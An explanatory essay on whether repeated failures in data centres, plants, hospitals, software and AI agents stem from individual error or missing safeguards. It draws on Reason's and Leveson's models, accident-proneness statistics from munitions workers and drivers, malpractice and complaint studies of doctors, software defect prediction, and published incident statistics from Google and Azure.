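# Individual error and missing controls as causes of repeated failures in automated systems

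## What a repeated failure is, and why error and missing controls are hard to separate

A repeated failure is a failure that resembles an earlier one in the same system or a similar one. Repeated failures occur in data centres, chemical plants, hospitals and aircraft, and in AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. People usually explain a run of such failures by saying either that somebody keeps making mistakes (a careless technician, say, or an unreliable AI model) or that nobody built the safeguard that would have caught the mistakes. An organisation that blames mistakes will spend money on retraining, disciplining or replacing whoever made them, while one that blames missing safeguards will spend it on redesigning the system.

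An invented case shows why the two accounts are hard to separate. An engineer at an online shop wants to delete a test database called orders-test but types orders-live, the name of the database that holds the shop's real orders. The deletion tool removes it without requiring confirmation. Customers cannot buy anything for three hours while her colleagues restore a copy from the night before.

This is an incident, an event in which a system caused harm or an unplanned loss of service. The mistyped command is the trigger, the event that set the incident off. It is also an individual error, an action or omission by one person or one AI model that departed from what the person intended or the task required. A confirmation prompt would have been a control, or safeguard, which is a technical or procedural barrier that prevents an error, catches it or limits its effect. The backup was also a control,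 and it partly worked, since the shop lost some hours and some orders rather than everything. If the engineer had noticed the wrong name before pressing Enter, the episode would have been a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not.

A contributing factor is any condition without which the incident would not have happened or would have been milder. Here the factors include the typing error, the lack of a prompt, the two database names that differ by one word, the permissions that let any engineer delete live data, and the age of the backup. This test cannot settle whether the engineer's error or the missing prompt caused the outage, because both were necessary for it.

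A control can also be missing in different ways, and the incident record should state which. There may never have been a confirmation prompt, or the team may have switched it off because it kept interrupting their scripts. The engineer may have used an option that bypasses it. The prompt may also be too weak because it appears so often that everybody presses Enter without reading it. An engineer who bypasses a prompt both makes an error and removes a control, so a reviewer could file the incident under either heading. Reviewers face the same choice when an AI agent takes the engineer's place, as in the dispute over an outage involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

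### Reason's person approach and system approach

The usual terms for this disagreement come from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short paper for doctors, distinguished a person approach from a system approach. The person approach starts with unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, and attributes them to forgetfulness, inattention, carelessness or poor motivation. Its remedies are therefore posters that appeal to fear, extra procedures, retraining, discipline and the threat of a lawsuit. At the shop, a manager who took this approach would warn the engineer and send round a memo about checking names.

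Adherents of the system approach expect people to err, even in the best organisations, and treat errors as consequences of the conditions people work under. After an accident, they ask how and why the defences failed before they ask who blundered. Reason pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move about. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

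Reason gave two sources for the holes in a system's defences. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people at the controls, and their effect on the defences is usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and they can lie dormant for years before a local trigger exposes them. In his account, nearly every accident combines the two. At Chernobyl the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. These were clear active failures, but Reason held that the absence of any culture of reporting mishaps in the Soviet Union also contributed crucially to the disaster.

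His important claim about repeated failures is that mishaps fall into patterns, and that the same circumstances provoke similar errors "regardless of the people involved". If he is right, the shop could dismiss its engineer and remain as exposed as before. He compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many one swats, until somebody drains the swamp. His evidence is thin. He cited a finding from aviation maintenance, where assessors judged some 90% of quality lapses blameless, but blameless lapses can still come repeatedly from one person who is new to the job or badly suited to it.

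Large software operators have since turned the system approach into a working rule. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how its engineers learn from outages, describes the incident review, or post-mortem, as a written account of an incident, its causes and the corrective actions taken afterwards. A corrective action is a step meant to prevent a repeat, and may be anything from retraining to redesign. Google's reviewers must assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. The chapter summarizes the idea as "You can't 'fix' people, but you can fix systems and processes." The rule has a practical purpose, since engineers who fear punishment hide their problems. However, blameless reviews are poor evidence that individuals do not matter, because their writers agreed in advance not to fault any individual.

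### Leveson's view of accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, moved the emphasis further from the individual. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) treats safety as a matter of keeping a system within constraints, such as a maximum pressure for a reactor. A controller, which may be a person or software, acts on a model of the state of the process, and feedback from the process keeps that model up to date. Accidents happen when the controllers and feedback do not enforce the constraints, which can occur even if no person or component has failed.

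Her example is a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. A catalyst happened to have just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so it kept the flow low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component, including the software, did what its specification required.

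Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, examined what operators knew when they acted wrongly before the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. They were restarting a reactor after maintenance. They increased the heat when it was already too high, did not respond to alarms and never used the manual trip switches. Most accident reports, she wrote, would label that a human failure and stop there. But nobody had trained the operators to start the plant up. The automated control system was designed for normal running and gave them little or no help, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up. They also believed, as the designers did, that the liquid they were using to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst. That had been true of the original catalyst,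 but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the test.

Leveson argues that the cause an investigator reports depends partly on the investigator. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, in Colombia, was cleared to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. The pilot typed R into the flight computer, as the chart suggested, but in the computer's database R stood for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson listed seven explanations for how the clearance led to the wrong entry. In two of them, the crew is at fault for not verifying the entry. In the others, the fault lies with the mismatch between chart and computer, the computer's lack of feedback, the airline's training, the companies that supplied the data, or the absence of an international standard. Each fully explains the sequence, so the events alone don't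 determine which one an investigator reports. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* makes the same point about methods in general, arguing that the assumptions in an accident model shape the analysis and therefore the results.

Workers under time pressure routinely depart from written instructions, and Leveson noted that they mostly do so for sensible reasons and without harm. So after an accident, an investigator can easily find somebody who broke a rule. The often-quoted statistic that operator error causes 70–80% of accidents may therefore reflect where investigators stop looking as much as what operators do.

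Leveson's view has critics who share her dislike of blame. In "Safe by design?", a post on his blog Surfing Complexity, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein contrasts her position with that of resilience engineering, a school of safety research. As he reads her, every accident goes back to a hazard that the design did not control, and a design that relies on people to improvise is already defective. Resilience engineers reply that every design has gaps, that people routinely improvise to fill them, and that investigators notice the improvisation only when it fails. Adding a control can then do harm if it stops people from making the adjustments that had kept the system running. Leveson's view is also rather easy to support in any single case, since investigators can always identify a missing control in hindsight. Her analysis is a good guide to where to look, but showing that a particular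 control would have ended a particular run of failures requires separate evidence.

### The case for attending to individuals

People in medicine adopted Reason's ideas early and later had doubts about them. Wachter (2012), in *Personal accountability in healthcare*, accepted that most errors come from good people trying their best, but objected to extending the no-blame approach to clinicians who are incompetent, intoxicated or habitually careless, or who will not follow reasonable safety rules.

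He described a 36-year-old man who was hit on the head playing basketball. The emergency doctor at his rural hospital, which had no scanner, feared bleeding in the brain and phoned a neurologist at the regional hospital to request a transfer. The neurologist refused, and refused again the next morning, when the patient was worse. The following day the doctor begged, and found another physician who accepted the patient. A scan there looked normal because the people who read it missed a subtle abnormality. When the man deteriorated overnight, a colleague called the neurologist at home. The neurologist said he would come in the morning, but by then the patient had died.

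Wachter acknowledged that better systems might have helped. But one physician made three bad decisions in the same case, and another agreed to the same transfer when asked. That fits badly with the idea that circumstances produce the same errors whoever is present, although the comparison is imperfect because the patient was visibly sicker by the time of the last request. Wachter also pointed out that Reason had never held the extreme view. In a 1997 book, Reason called a no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable" and wanted severe sanctions for a small number of egregious acts.

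*A case for revisiting peer review* recounts an argument that began in 1989, when Donald Berwick, a champion of system-wide improvement in healthcare, attacked what he called the Theory of Bad Apples. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, replied with evidence that 5–10% of physicians were incompetent or otherwise problematic, and argued that removing extreme outliers could improve the whole distribution. The reply omits the share of harm those physicians caused, which matters most here. Removing a tenth of doctors would help much more if they accounted for half of the serious errors than if they accounted for an eighth.

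Wachter described a set of questions that safety specialists Allan Frankel and Michael Leonard devised for deciding whether punishment may be appropriate. One, a substitution test, is whether people with similar training and experience would probably have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. Another is whether the individual has a history of unsafe acts. Both are useful well beyond discipline, because they replace an opinion about someone's character with a comparison that others can check.

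In *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety*, Wachter and Pronovost (2009) proposed penalties for clinicians who repeatedly fail to wash their hands, mostly suspension of the right to practise in the hospital. Their conditions included strong evidence that the practice reduces harm, fair auditing, and prior changes to the hospital that make compliance easy. Blame thus becomes appropriate only after the hospital has done its part. Even then, individual error is hard to separate from missing controls. Wachter quoted Lucian Leape, a founder of the patient safety movement, who agreed that there are bad doctors and added that tolerating them is "just another systems problem". A hospital that has no way to notice and stop a dangerous doctor is missing a control.

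### Three levels of recurrence

People have to decide that a failure is a recurrence before they can explain why it recurred. A failure is a recurrence if it shares a stated feature with an earlier one. That feature may be the trigger, the mechanism (the steps that lead from trigger to harm) or the missing control. Two incidents can match on one feature and differ on the others. Suppose the shop has three more incidents in the months after the database was deleted.

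| Later incident | Same trigger: a mistyped name | Same mechanism: deletion of the live orders database | Same missing control: no confirmation of a risky command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another engineer mistypes a server's name and restarts the live payment server | Yes | No | Yes |
| A nightly clean-up program follows an outdated list and deletes the orders database | No | Yes | No; a prompt is useless with nobody at the keyboard, and the database needed a lock |
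| An engineer publishes a file that sets every price to zero | No | No | Yes |

A manager who counts mistyped names finds one repeat and will want more careful typing. A manager who counts lost databases finds a different repeat, and one who counts missing confirmations finds two. All of these counts are correct, but each implies a remedy, so the choice of what to count can decide whether people blame error or missing controls before anyone has examined the evidence.

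Real incidents raise the same difficulty. According to Leveson, the chemical reaction behind the Moerdijk explosion had already led to similar incidents at other Shell installations, where special conditions prevented an explosion. A search of Shell's records for earlier explosions would have missed these incidents. Honeycomb, a software company, had two outages with nearly identical failure modes that affected the same components, but it classed them as related rather than identical because its engineers had responded to them differently.

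Hochstein argues that incidents never repeat exactly but their patterns do. In Surfing Complexity's *The same incident never happens twice, but the patterns recur* (2025), he complained that organisations look at the wrong level of abstraction. His main example is saturation, which means running out of some resource. A system can exhaust its memory, disk space or network bandwidth, or reach a limit that its operators did not know existed. A team that sees only "the disk filled up" will buy a larger disk and regard the next shortage as something new. Similarly, an expired certificate, a digital credential with an end date, belongs to a larger family of failures in which software changes its behaviour because time has passed. Hochstein found saturation in public accounts of incidents at Canva, Slack, OpenAI, Cloudflare, Uber and Rogers. This is his own reading of a handful of write-ups, and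 he did not count the incidents where saturation played no part, so it shows that the pattern is real but not how common it is.

Leveson's 2026 paper contains a similar ladder of causes. The events and mechanisms that lead directly to a loss are usually unique to one accident. Above them are conditions such as a bad valve design, which often apply to several accidents in a limited context. At the top are inadequate controls, such as poor management of change, which apply across an organisation or an industry. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, a study of failed engineering projects, also reports that accidents in different industries have similar causes, even though their scenarios differ.

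Almost any two incidents match if the description is general enough. For example, Hochstein listed production pressure among his recurring patterns and Leveson listed it among her systemic causes, but most organisations are under production pressure even on days when nothing breaks. A claim that a failure has recurred is informative only if the shared feature is specific enough that a later failure could have lacked it, and it is best to write that feature down before counting repeats.

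### Why the share of human error has no single value

A simple model makes the entanglement of errors and controls exact:

failures = actions × error rate × share of errors that controls let through

Exposure is the number of actions that could lead to a failure. Suppose the shop's engineers carry out 10,000 risky actions a year and make an error in 0.2% of them, and the shop's controls let half of the errors through. That gives 20 errors and 10 failures a year. The shop could halve the errors with better training, or improve the controls until they let only 10% through.

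| Change | Errors | Share let through | Failures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50% | 10 | – |
| Halve the errors | 10 | 50% | 5 | 50% |
| Improve the controls | 20 | 10% | 2 | 80% |
| Both | 10 | 10% | 1 | 90% |

The separate reductions, 50% and 80%, add up to 130% because some failures are counted twice. Of the original ten failures, training alone would prevent five and better controls alone would prevent eight. On average, four failures belong to both groups because either change would have prevented them, so they are equally attributable to the engineer and the prompt. The number of failures that training gets credit for preventing also depends on the order of the changes. If training comes first, it reduces failures from ten to five, and the controls then remove four more. If the controls come first, they remove eight and training removes one.

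Failures would fall to zero if engineers never erred, and also if controls caught every error. In that sense, each factor accounts for 100% of the failures. The share due to human error therefore has no single value, and an investigator who gives a percentage has chosen, perhaps without noticing, how to divide the failures between error and missing controls.

Training and new controls can be compared by how many repeat failures each would prevent, and at what cost. Suppose training costs £10,000 and prevents five failures, at £2,000 each, while the controls cost £40,000 and prevent eight, at £5,000 each. If staff have already had the training, the controls prevent only four more failures, at £10,000 each. Whether that is worth paying depends on what an outage costs and how much the extra prompts slow everyone down.

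The model simplifies real operations in some ways that affect the answer. The 0.2% combines many kinds of error. If mistyped names make up four of the 20 errors, a memo that eliminated mistyping would prevent two of the ten failures, whereas a prompt acts on every kind of error it covers. Leveson quoted the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen making a similar point, that if one root cause is avoided, another will very likely trigger the accident later. Wachter's concern also applies to this arithmetic. If one engineer makes 12 of the 20 errors, moving her to other work prevents six failures, minus any her replacement causes.

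The factors are not independent. A tired engineer makes more typing mistakes and also approves more prompts without checking them. Leveson observed that precautions against error often decay as people adapt their work to save effort, so a control that misses 10% of errors in its first month may miss considerably more a year later.

Hochstein doubts that anyone can make the forecast this requires. In another post on Surfing Complexity, he argued that calling something the root cause means predicting that it will matter most in future incidents, and that organisations have a poor record of predicting those. He is probably right about a single rare catastrophe. The task is easier with thousands of similar actions a year, because an operator needs to know only the failure rates and doesn't have to predict the next incident.

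A count of failures doesn't show how many errors people make or what share of them get past the controls. Ten failures a year could come from 20 errors with half let through, or from 100 errors with a tenth let through, and the sensible investment would be different in each case. To know which case it is in, the shop has to know how many errors its controls caught. These caught errors are near misses, which Reason wanted organisations to report and analyse along with their accidents.

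## Testing whether failures follow particular people

Incident records usually show who made the change or typed the command that set off an incident. To test the claim that a few people cause most of the failures, an investigator can count incidents per person and see whether the same names recur. Some names would recur even if everyone were equally careful, so the investigator first has to work out how many to expect.

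### What chance alone produces

Suppose a company has 200 engineers and 100 incidents in a year, and every engineer is equally likely to set off each one. The average is 0.5 incidents per engineer. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare and independent events, gives the share of engineers who will have exactly k incidents when the average is m:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

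With m = 0.5, the share with no incidents is e^(−0.5), or 60.7%. The rest follow in the same way.

| Incidents per engineer | Share of engineers | Engineers out of 200 | Incidents they account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% | 121.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 30.3% | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 15.2 | 30.3 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| 4 or more | 0.2% | 0.4 | 1.4 |

About 18 engineers have two or more incidents. They make up 9% of the staff and account for 39% of the incidents, although they are assumed to be no worse than anyone else. There is a 30% chance that at least one engineer will have four or more. If the company dismissed all 18 and hired average replacements, it should expect 100 incidents again the following year.

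In *Accident Proneness*, a history of the idea that some people attract accidents, Haight (2001) describes the "Great Percentage Fallacy", the mistake of blaming accidents on the small group of people who had them. He repeats an example from 1956 that shows how this group shrinks as the period gets shorter. Britain had some 6 million licensed drivers in 1952, and at most 200,000 of them were in an accident that injured someone, so about 3% of drivers had all of these accidents. In an average hour that year, 25 drivers had all of the accidents.

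Counting incidents per person tests only whether people differ in how often they cause incidents, so errors can still be important when the counts match chance. If all 200 engineers mistype names at the same rate and no prompt stops them, the number of incidents per engineer will follow a Poisson distribution, even though a single prompt might prevent most of the incidents.

### Detecting more clustering than chance allows

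In a Poisson distribution the variance, which measures how widely the counts spread around their average, equals the mean. If people have different underlying rates, the spread grows:

variance of counts = mean + variance of the underlying rates

In a group of 200, chance alone usually produces a ratio of variance to mean between about 0.8 and 1.2. A ratio of 1.5 is therefore good evidence that the rates differ, but 1.1 is not.

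The classic data come from British munitions factories in the First World War. Major Greenwood and Hilda Woods, working for the government's Industrial Fatigue Research Board, counted the accidents that 647 women making six-inch shells had over five weeks in early 1918. Haight reproduces their figures.

| Accidents | Women observed | Expected from chance | Expected from the negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
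| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The mean number of accidents per woman is 0.47 and the variance is 0.69, about 1.5 times the mean. More women had no accidents, and more had several, than would be expected by chance. The 68 women with at least two accidents were 11% of the workforce and had 56% of the accidents. By chance, 8% of the workforce would have had at least two accidents, and their accidents would have made up 37% of the total.

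The last column uses the negative binomial distribution, which Greenwood and the statistician Udny Yule derived in 1920. They assumed that each woman's accidents follow a Poisson distribution, but that the average differs from woman to woman, with many low averages and a few high ones. The variance of the counts is then m + m²/k, where m is the mean and a small k means that people differ a great deal. For the shell workers k is about 1, so the standard deviation of their underlying rates was about equal to the mean. Haight thinks the differences between the two fits are too small to matter. That seems too dismissive, since 26 women had three or more accidents and about eight would be expected by chance.

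*Practical Applications of the Statistics of Repeated Events, Particularly to Industrial Accidents* (Newbold, 1927) offered factory managers a quicker check. If everyone runs the same risk, the mean number of accidents per person should be m = −ln(share of people with none). Among the shell workers, 69% had none, which implies a mean of 0.37. The actual mean was 0.47, so workers with repeated accidents were raising it. Newbold wanted managers to know whether a few people were inflating a department's accident rate or whether to look for the cause in shared conditions.

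These tests can't distinguish unequal exposure from unequal care. Suppose that 40 of the company's 200 engineers release 150 changes a year each, while the other 160 release 25 each. All the engineers are equally careful, so each of the 10,000 changes has the same 1% chance of causing an incident. The busy engineers average 1.5 incidents and the others 0.25. The mean is still 0.5, but the variance is now 0.75, and 11% of the engineers account for about 55% of the incidents. This is almost exactly the clustering found among the shell workers.

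The difference disappears when incidents are divided by the number of changes, since the busy engineers had 60 incidents in 6,000 changes and the others had 40 in 4,000, a rate of 1% for both groups. An engineer's change failure rate, the share of their changes that cause a failure needing repair, is therefore fairer than a count of incidents. But it is easy to read too much into a rate based on few changes. An engineer with one incident in 25 changes has a rate of 4%, four times the average. The rate also counts correcting a spelling mistake and rebuilding a database equally, although their risks of failure differ.

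When each person has few incidents, chance can also hide real differences between people, and the remedy is to observe them for longer. Newbold described 134 miners from one pit, of whom 103 made no sickness claims in a year, 27 made one and 4 made two. The Poisson distribution fits these figures almost exactly, but she was confident that a longer record would show the men to be unequal.

### The rise and fall of accident proneness

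Greenwood and Woods attributed repeated accidents under uniform conditions to personality without having examined anyone's personality, as Rodgers and Blanchard (1993) point out in *Accident Proneness*, a review for the US aviation regulator. The idea soon became known as accident proneness. According to Cresswell and Froggatt (1962), in *Accident proneness, or variable accident tendency?*, many people used the term to mean that some lasting personal characteristic makes a person always more likely than colleagues to have an accident, even when exposed to equal risk.

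A good fit to the negative binomial cannot establish that people have different personal accident rates, because the same distribution also arises if their work is unequally dangerous. Haight's notes on the shell workers mention that the figures combined different periods, factories and perhaps shifts. In 1941 the statistician J. O. Irwin proved that the distribution can also come from what he called contagion, in which all workers start out equal and each accident makes the next one more likely. For example, a worker who burns her hand may fumble with the bandage on and have another accident. The three explanations call for different remedies, but all of them can produce the same table of counts.

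Newbold understood better than most who later cited her that no statistical adjustment could separate a worker's personal tendency from a constant difference in outside risk, and she looked for other evidence. Her data covered 16,188 minor injuries among some 9,000 workers, in groups chosen to have work as uniform as possible. If the tendency belongs to the person, workers with many accidents in one period should have many in the next. In nine of the 11 groups she could check, the two counts had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.6 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). A dangerous workbench could also produce this correlation. But in four groups at one factory, the ambulance room also treated workers' injuries from home, and workers who were hurt more at work also tended to be hurt more at home, with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3. A dangerous workbench would not explain this second correlation,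 although a greater readiness to visit the ambulance room might.

Belief in accident proneness then grew beyond what the evidence supported. Psychologists looked for tests that would identify accident-prone people before they were hired. Eric Farmer and E. G. Chambers gave 128 bus drivers a series of tests and followed their accidents for five years. No test score correlated significantly with accidents. Farmer and Chambers then compared the top and bottom quarters of drivers on one kind of test, found significant differences in accidents in three of the five years, and declared accident proneness "no longer a theory but an established fact". By 1938 a report to the US Congress described a small group of drivers as definitely accident prone. Haight thinks the idea appealed to public agencies because cancelling a few licences is cheaper than rebuilding roads.

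Criticism of the idea of accident-proneness grew after the Second World War. Arbous and Kerrich (1951), in *Accident statistics and the concept of accident-proneness*, praised the early statisticians but attacked nearly everybody who had built on their work. Haight quotes their verdict that "accident-prone Percy" was a figment of wishful thinking. A year later A. M. Adelstein published a study of shunters on the South African railways, who did dangerous and fairly uniform work. The men with the most accidents in their first year did not do worse than the others by a statistically significant margin over the next three. He found no correlation between injuries at work and at home, which contradicts Newbold. He found stronger evidence of real differences among 122 men whom he could follow for 11 years, but judged these differences to be of little practical importance compared with chance.

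Haight says that Arbous and Kerrich believed removing the people with the most accidents would have little or no effect on later totals. The shell workers' figures allow a rough check. If each woman had a fixed personal rate, as the negative binomial model supposes, then a woman with x accidents in one period should expect m(k + x)/(k + m) in the next period of the same length. A woman with three accidents should expect 1.3, which is well above the average of 0.47 but less than half her earlier total. The 68 repeaters, who had 56% of the accidents in the first period, would have about 25% in the second. Replacing all of them with average workers would prevent about 15% of accidents, far less than the 56% a manager might hope for after reading the first table. This estimate also assumes that every difference between the women was personal.

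Few researchers now defend accident proneness as a fixed trait. Rodgers and Blanchard found no controlled study in which psychological screening had reduced accidents, and they cite a conclusion that the people who have repeated accidents are mostly a group whose members keep changing. *Born to Be a Risky Driver?*, a study of temperament and driving, reports wide agreement on a weaker claim, that some cognitive and personality differences affect how likely a person is to crash. Haight himself guesses that clumsy people exist and compensate for their clumsiness.

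### Complaints and malpractice claims against doctors

The best evidence that individuals matter comes from medicine, where researchers can follow tens of thousands of people for a decade. *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (Bismark, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) is based on 18,907 formal complaints that patients made against 11,148 Australian doctors between 2000 and 2011. The complaints came from the public complaints commissions in seven of the country's eight states and territories, which have 90% of its doctors. From each doctor's first complaint onward, the researchers estimated how the risk of another depended on the number so far, adjusting for specialty, age, sex, state and urban or rural location.

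Three per cent of doctors accounted for 49% of the complaints. By a rough calculation, if the complaints had been spread at random among some 79,000 doctors, the 3% with the most would have received about a quarter of them, so the actual share was about twice what chance would produce.

The pattern of repeat complaints is more persuasive. Compared with doctors who had one complaint, those with two had nearly twice the risk of another, those with five had six times the risk, and those with ten or more had 30 times the risk. After a fifth complaint, a doctor had a 59% chance of another within a year. If complaints were random, a doctor's past complaints would not predict future ones. Workload can't easily explain the highest risks either, since it is hard to believe that any doctor sees 30 times as many patients as a colleague in the same specialty.

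Studdert, Bismark and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, applied similar methods to a United States national register of 66,426 malpractice claims paid on behalf of 54,099 physicians between 2005 and 2014. About 1% of all physicians, roughly 8,700 people, had two or more paid claims, and together they accounted for 32% of paid claims. If claims had been distributed at random, only about 2,400 physicians would have had two or more, accounting for 7% of claims. Compared with a physician who had one paid claim, a physician with three had three times the risk of another, and a 24% chance of one within two years.

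The 32% figure is still a poor guide to what removing these physicians would achieve, because it includes the claims that first revealed them as repeaters. If regulators had barred every physician from practice immediately after a second paid claim, they would have prevented only third and later claims, which were between 5% and 6% of the total. Barring everyone after a first claim would have prevented 19%, but it would have removed 54,099 physicians. The 19% also doesn't account for claims that their replacements would incur.

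Both studies show that complaints and claims follow particular doctors. It is harder to tell whether the doctors are the cause, because specialty and place also matter. Studdert and colleagues found that neurosurgeons' risk was four times that of psychiatrists. In Australia, the risk in one state was more than twice that in another, even after the researchers adjusted for everything else they had measured, which suggests that local conditions or complaint procedures affect the number of complaints. Within a specialty, some doctors take sicker patients or work in worse hospitals, and neither study could fully adjust for these differences.

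Another Australian study, *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators*, shows how much such adjustments can change a result. It covered other health practitioners as well as doctors. Men received 41 complaints per 1,000 years of practice and women 9, a ratio of nearly five. After the researchers allowed for working hours, profession and other factors, the ratio fell to 1.5.

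A complaint or a payment is also an imperfect sign of an error. The Australian commissions generally do not rule on whether a complaint has merit, and nearly a quarter of the complaints concerned communication, such as a doctor's manner. But Bismark and colleagues got very similar results from a subset of about 10,000 complaints that suggested more serious concerns. Stanford Law School's *Small share of physicians account for bulk of malpractice claims* (2016) reports that only 3% of the claims in the American data had gone to a verdict for the plaintiff, and the rest were settlements.

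Something like Irwin's contagion may also occur in claims against doctors. *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* describes a possible "blood in the water" effect, in which lawyers are more willing to sue a physician who is known to have paid before. In Australia, a doctor's risk of a new complaint was highest in the first six months after the last one. This pattern could reflect such an effect, a doctor going through a bad year, or fixed differences between doctors, since those with the highest complaint rates will receive their next complaint soonest.

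A stronger test would follow doctors who change hospitals. If a surgeon's rate stays high at her new hospital and her successor at the old one has an ordinary rate, the surgeon is more likely to be the cause. If her successor has the same high rate, the hospital is more likely to be the cause. Newbold's comparison of injuries at home and at work followed the same logic, and a software company can apply it whenever an engineer changes teams.

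### Experience as a predictor of faulty software changes

Software researchers have also studied individual differences by trying to predict which changes will be faulty. The method, called just-in-time defect prediction, fits a model to measured features of past changes whose outcomes are known. The model then estimates the risk of a new change as soon as a developer submits it.

A widely used version by Yasutaka Kamei and colleagues, listed in *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017), has 14 measures in five groups. Size covers the lines that a change adds and deletes, and diffusion covers how many files and parts of the system it touches. Purpose records whether the change repairs an earlier defect, and history includes how many developers have worked on the files before. The experience group has three measures: the number of changes the developer has made before,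 the number made to the same subsystem, and a count that favours recent work. The 2017 paper traces all three to work by Audris Mockus, who published *Predicting risk of software changes* with David Weiss in 2000. For the count that favours recent work, *The Need for a Fine-grained approach in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2021) gives each past change a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is its age in years, so a change made a year ago counts half as much as one made today.

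Researchers therefore treat who made a change as one source of risk among several, and most of the 14 measures describe the change or the files it touches. Including experience among the measures doesn't show how much it adds to a risk estimate once the change's size and diffusion are known. Even a strong association between experience and failures would need careful interpretation. Companies tend to give their most difficult changes to their most experienced engineers, which makes experience look less protective than it is. Newcomers who make many mistakes may also leave early, which would make it look as though those who stayed had learned.

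Inexperience also differs from proneness because it is a stage that everybody passes through, so replacing one inexperienced engineer with another leaves the risk where it was. Adelstein found that experience affected the accidents of newly hired shunters and that the effect soon faded. A company with the same pattern in its software could add a control, such as requiring a second reviewer for an engineer's first 50 changes. *Raise or Check?* (2026), a study of automated security testing, similarly uses Kamei's measures, including experience, to decide how much additional fuzzing a change should get (fuzzing means running a program on many unusual inputs to see whether it fails).

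### The substitution test

These statistical methods need many incidents, and an investigator often has only one. The substitution test, which Wachter described for hospitals, can work with a single case. If a reviewer finds that comparable people would probably have made the same mistake, replacing the person who made it will leave another failure about as likely as before.

The answer depends on whom the reviewer substitutes. An engineer in her second week may fail the test when compared with colleagues who have ten years' experience, but pass when compared with other newcomers. In that case, the useful finding is that the company let people in their second week delete live databases. The test also sets a demanding standard, because the engineer passes only if a competent colleague would probably have made the same decision. If three in ten would have, she fails, but the company can still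 expect the failure to recur after she leaves.

The test works less well for slips than for deliberate decisions, such as the neurologist's refusals to accept a patient with a head injury. The engineer at the online shop typed orders-live instead of orders-test, and her colleagues will say they would not have done the same. If people make this kind of slip in 0.2% of commands, each colleague would be right 998 times in 1,000, but so would the engineer. For slips, the reviewer should instead ask whether comparable people make the error about as often, which again requires looking at rates and exposure.

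The test's main weakness is that the person judging usually knows the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable after it has happened. A manager who knows that the deletion closed the shop for three hours sees the word "live" on the screen as an obvious warning, but the engineer saw one of many similar names on an ordinary afternoon. The bias makes reviewers overestimate how many other people would have noticed, so they are more likely to attribute the failure to individual error.

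Reviewers can reduce the bias by giving several colleagues the information the person had just before the decision and asking each separately what they would do next. They should leave out the outcome and mix in some cases that ended well, since people who know they are reading about an incident will look for the mistake. For an AI agent, an investigator can make the substitution by rerunning the incident with another model. For people, the nearest equivalent is a record of what colleagues did in the same position. The shop's command history, for example, would show how often other engineers confused the two databases in commands that only read data and so did no harm. If they did so as often as she did, she was unlucky that one of her mistakes was in a command that did harm.

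## Reading cause statistics from large collections of incident reviews

Substitution tests and counts of incidents per person need detailed records from one organisation. Some large operators and researchers have instead sorted hundreds or thousands of incidents by cause and published the share for each. These statistics include a figure of 92% that could be used to blame people for outages and one of 41% that could be used to blame software. Both can be correct because they measure different things in different sets of incidents.

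### Historical figures from Google and Microsoft

Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on a sample of thousands of reviews of outages from 2010 to 2017. Google's engineers wrote the reviews on a standard template that records both a trigger and a root cause, so the company could publish a table of each. Binary pushes, which release a new version of a program, triggered 37% of outages. Configuration pushes, which release new settings, triggered 31%, and hardware triggered 2%. The listed root causes are software (41.35%), development process failure (20.23%), complex system behaviours (16.90%), deployment planning (6.74%) and network failure (2.75%). These five add up to 88%, and Google did not list the rest.

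Both tables describe the same outages. When a faulty program goes live and crashes, the outage counts as a "binary push" in the first table and probably as "software" in the second. The two kinds of push together triggered 68% of outages, which is a good reason to examine how a company releases changes. But people wrote and approved those changes, so the figure would be the same whether Google's engineers were careless or its release tools tested too little. "Development process failure" and "deployment planning" sound like missing controls, but the tables include no definitions, and Google did not report how often two reviewers would have chosen the same category.

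*What bugs cause production cloud incidents* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studied severe incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. According to a blog summary, the paper covered all 112 high-severity incidents between March and September 2018 whose root cause was a software bug. Bugs caused about 40% of incidents in that period, so the total was around 280. The detailed percentages cover only the incidents caused by bugs, of which faulty error handling made up 31% and changes in data formats 21%. In one format change, a service that used to return an empty list when it found nothing began to return an error code, which broke the programs that relied on it.

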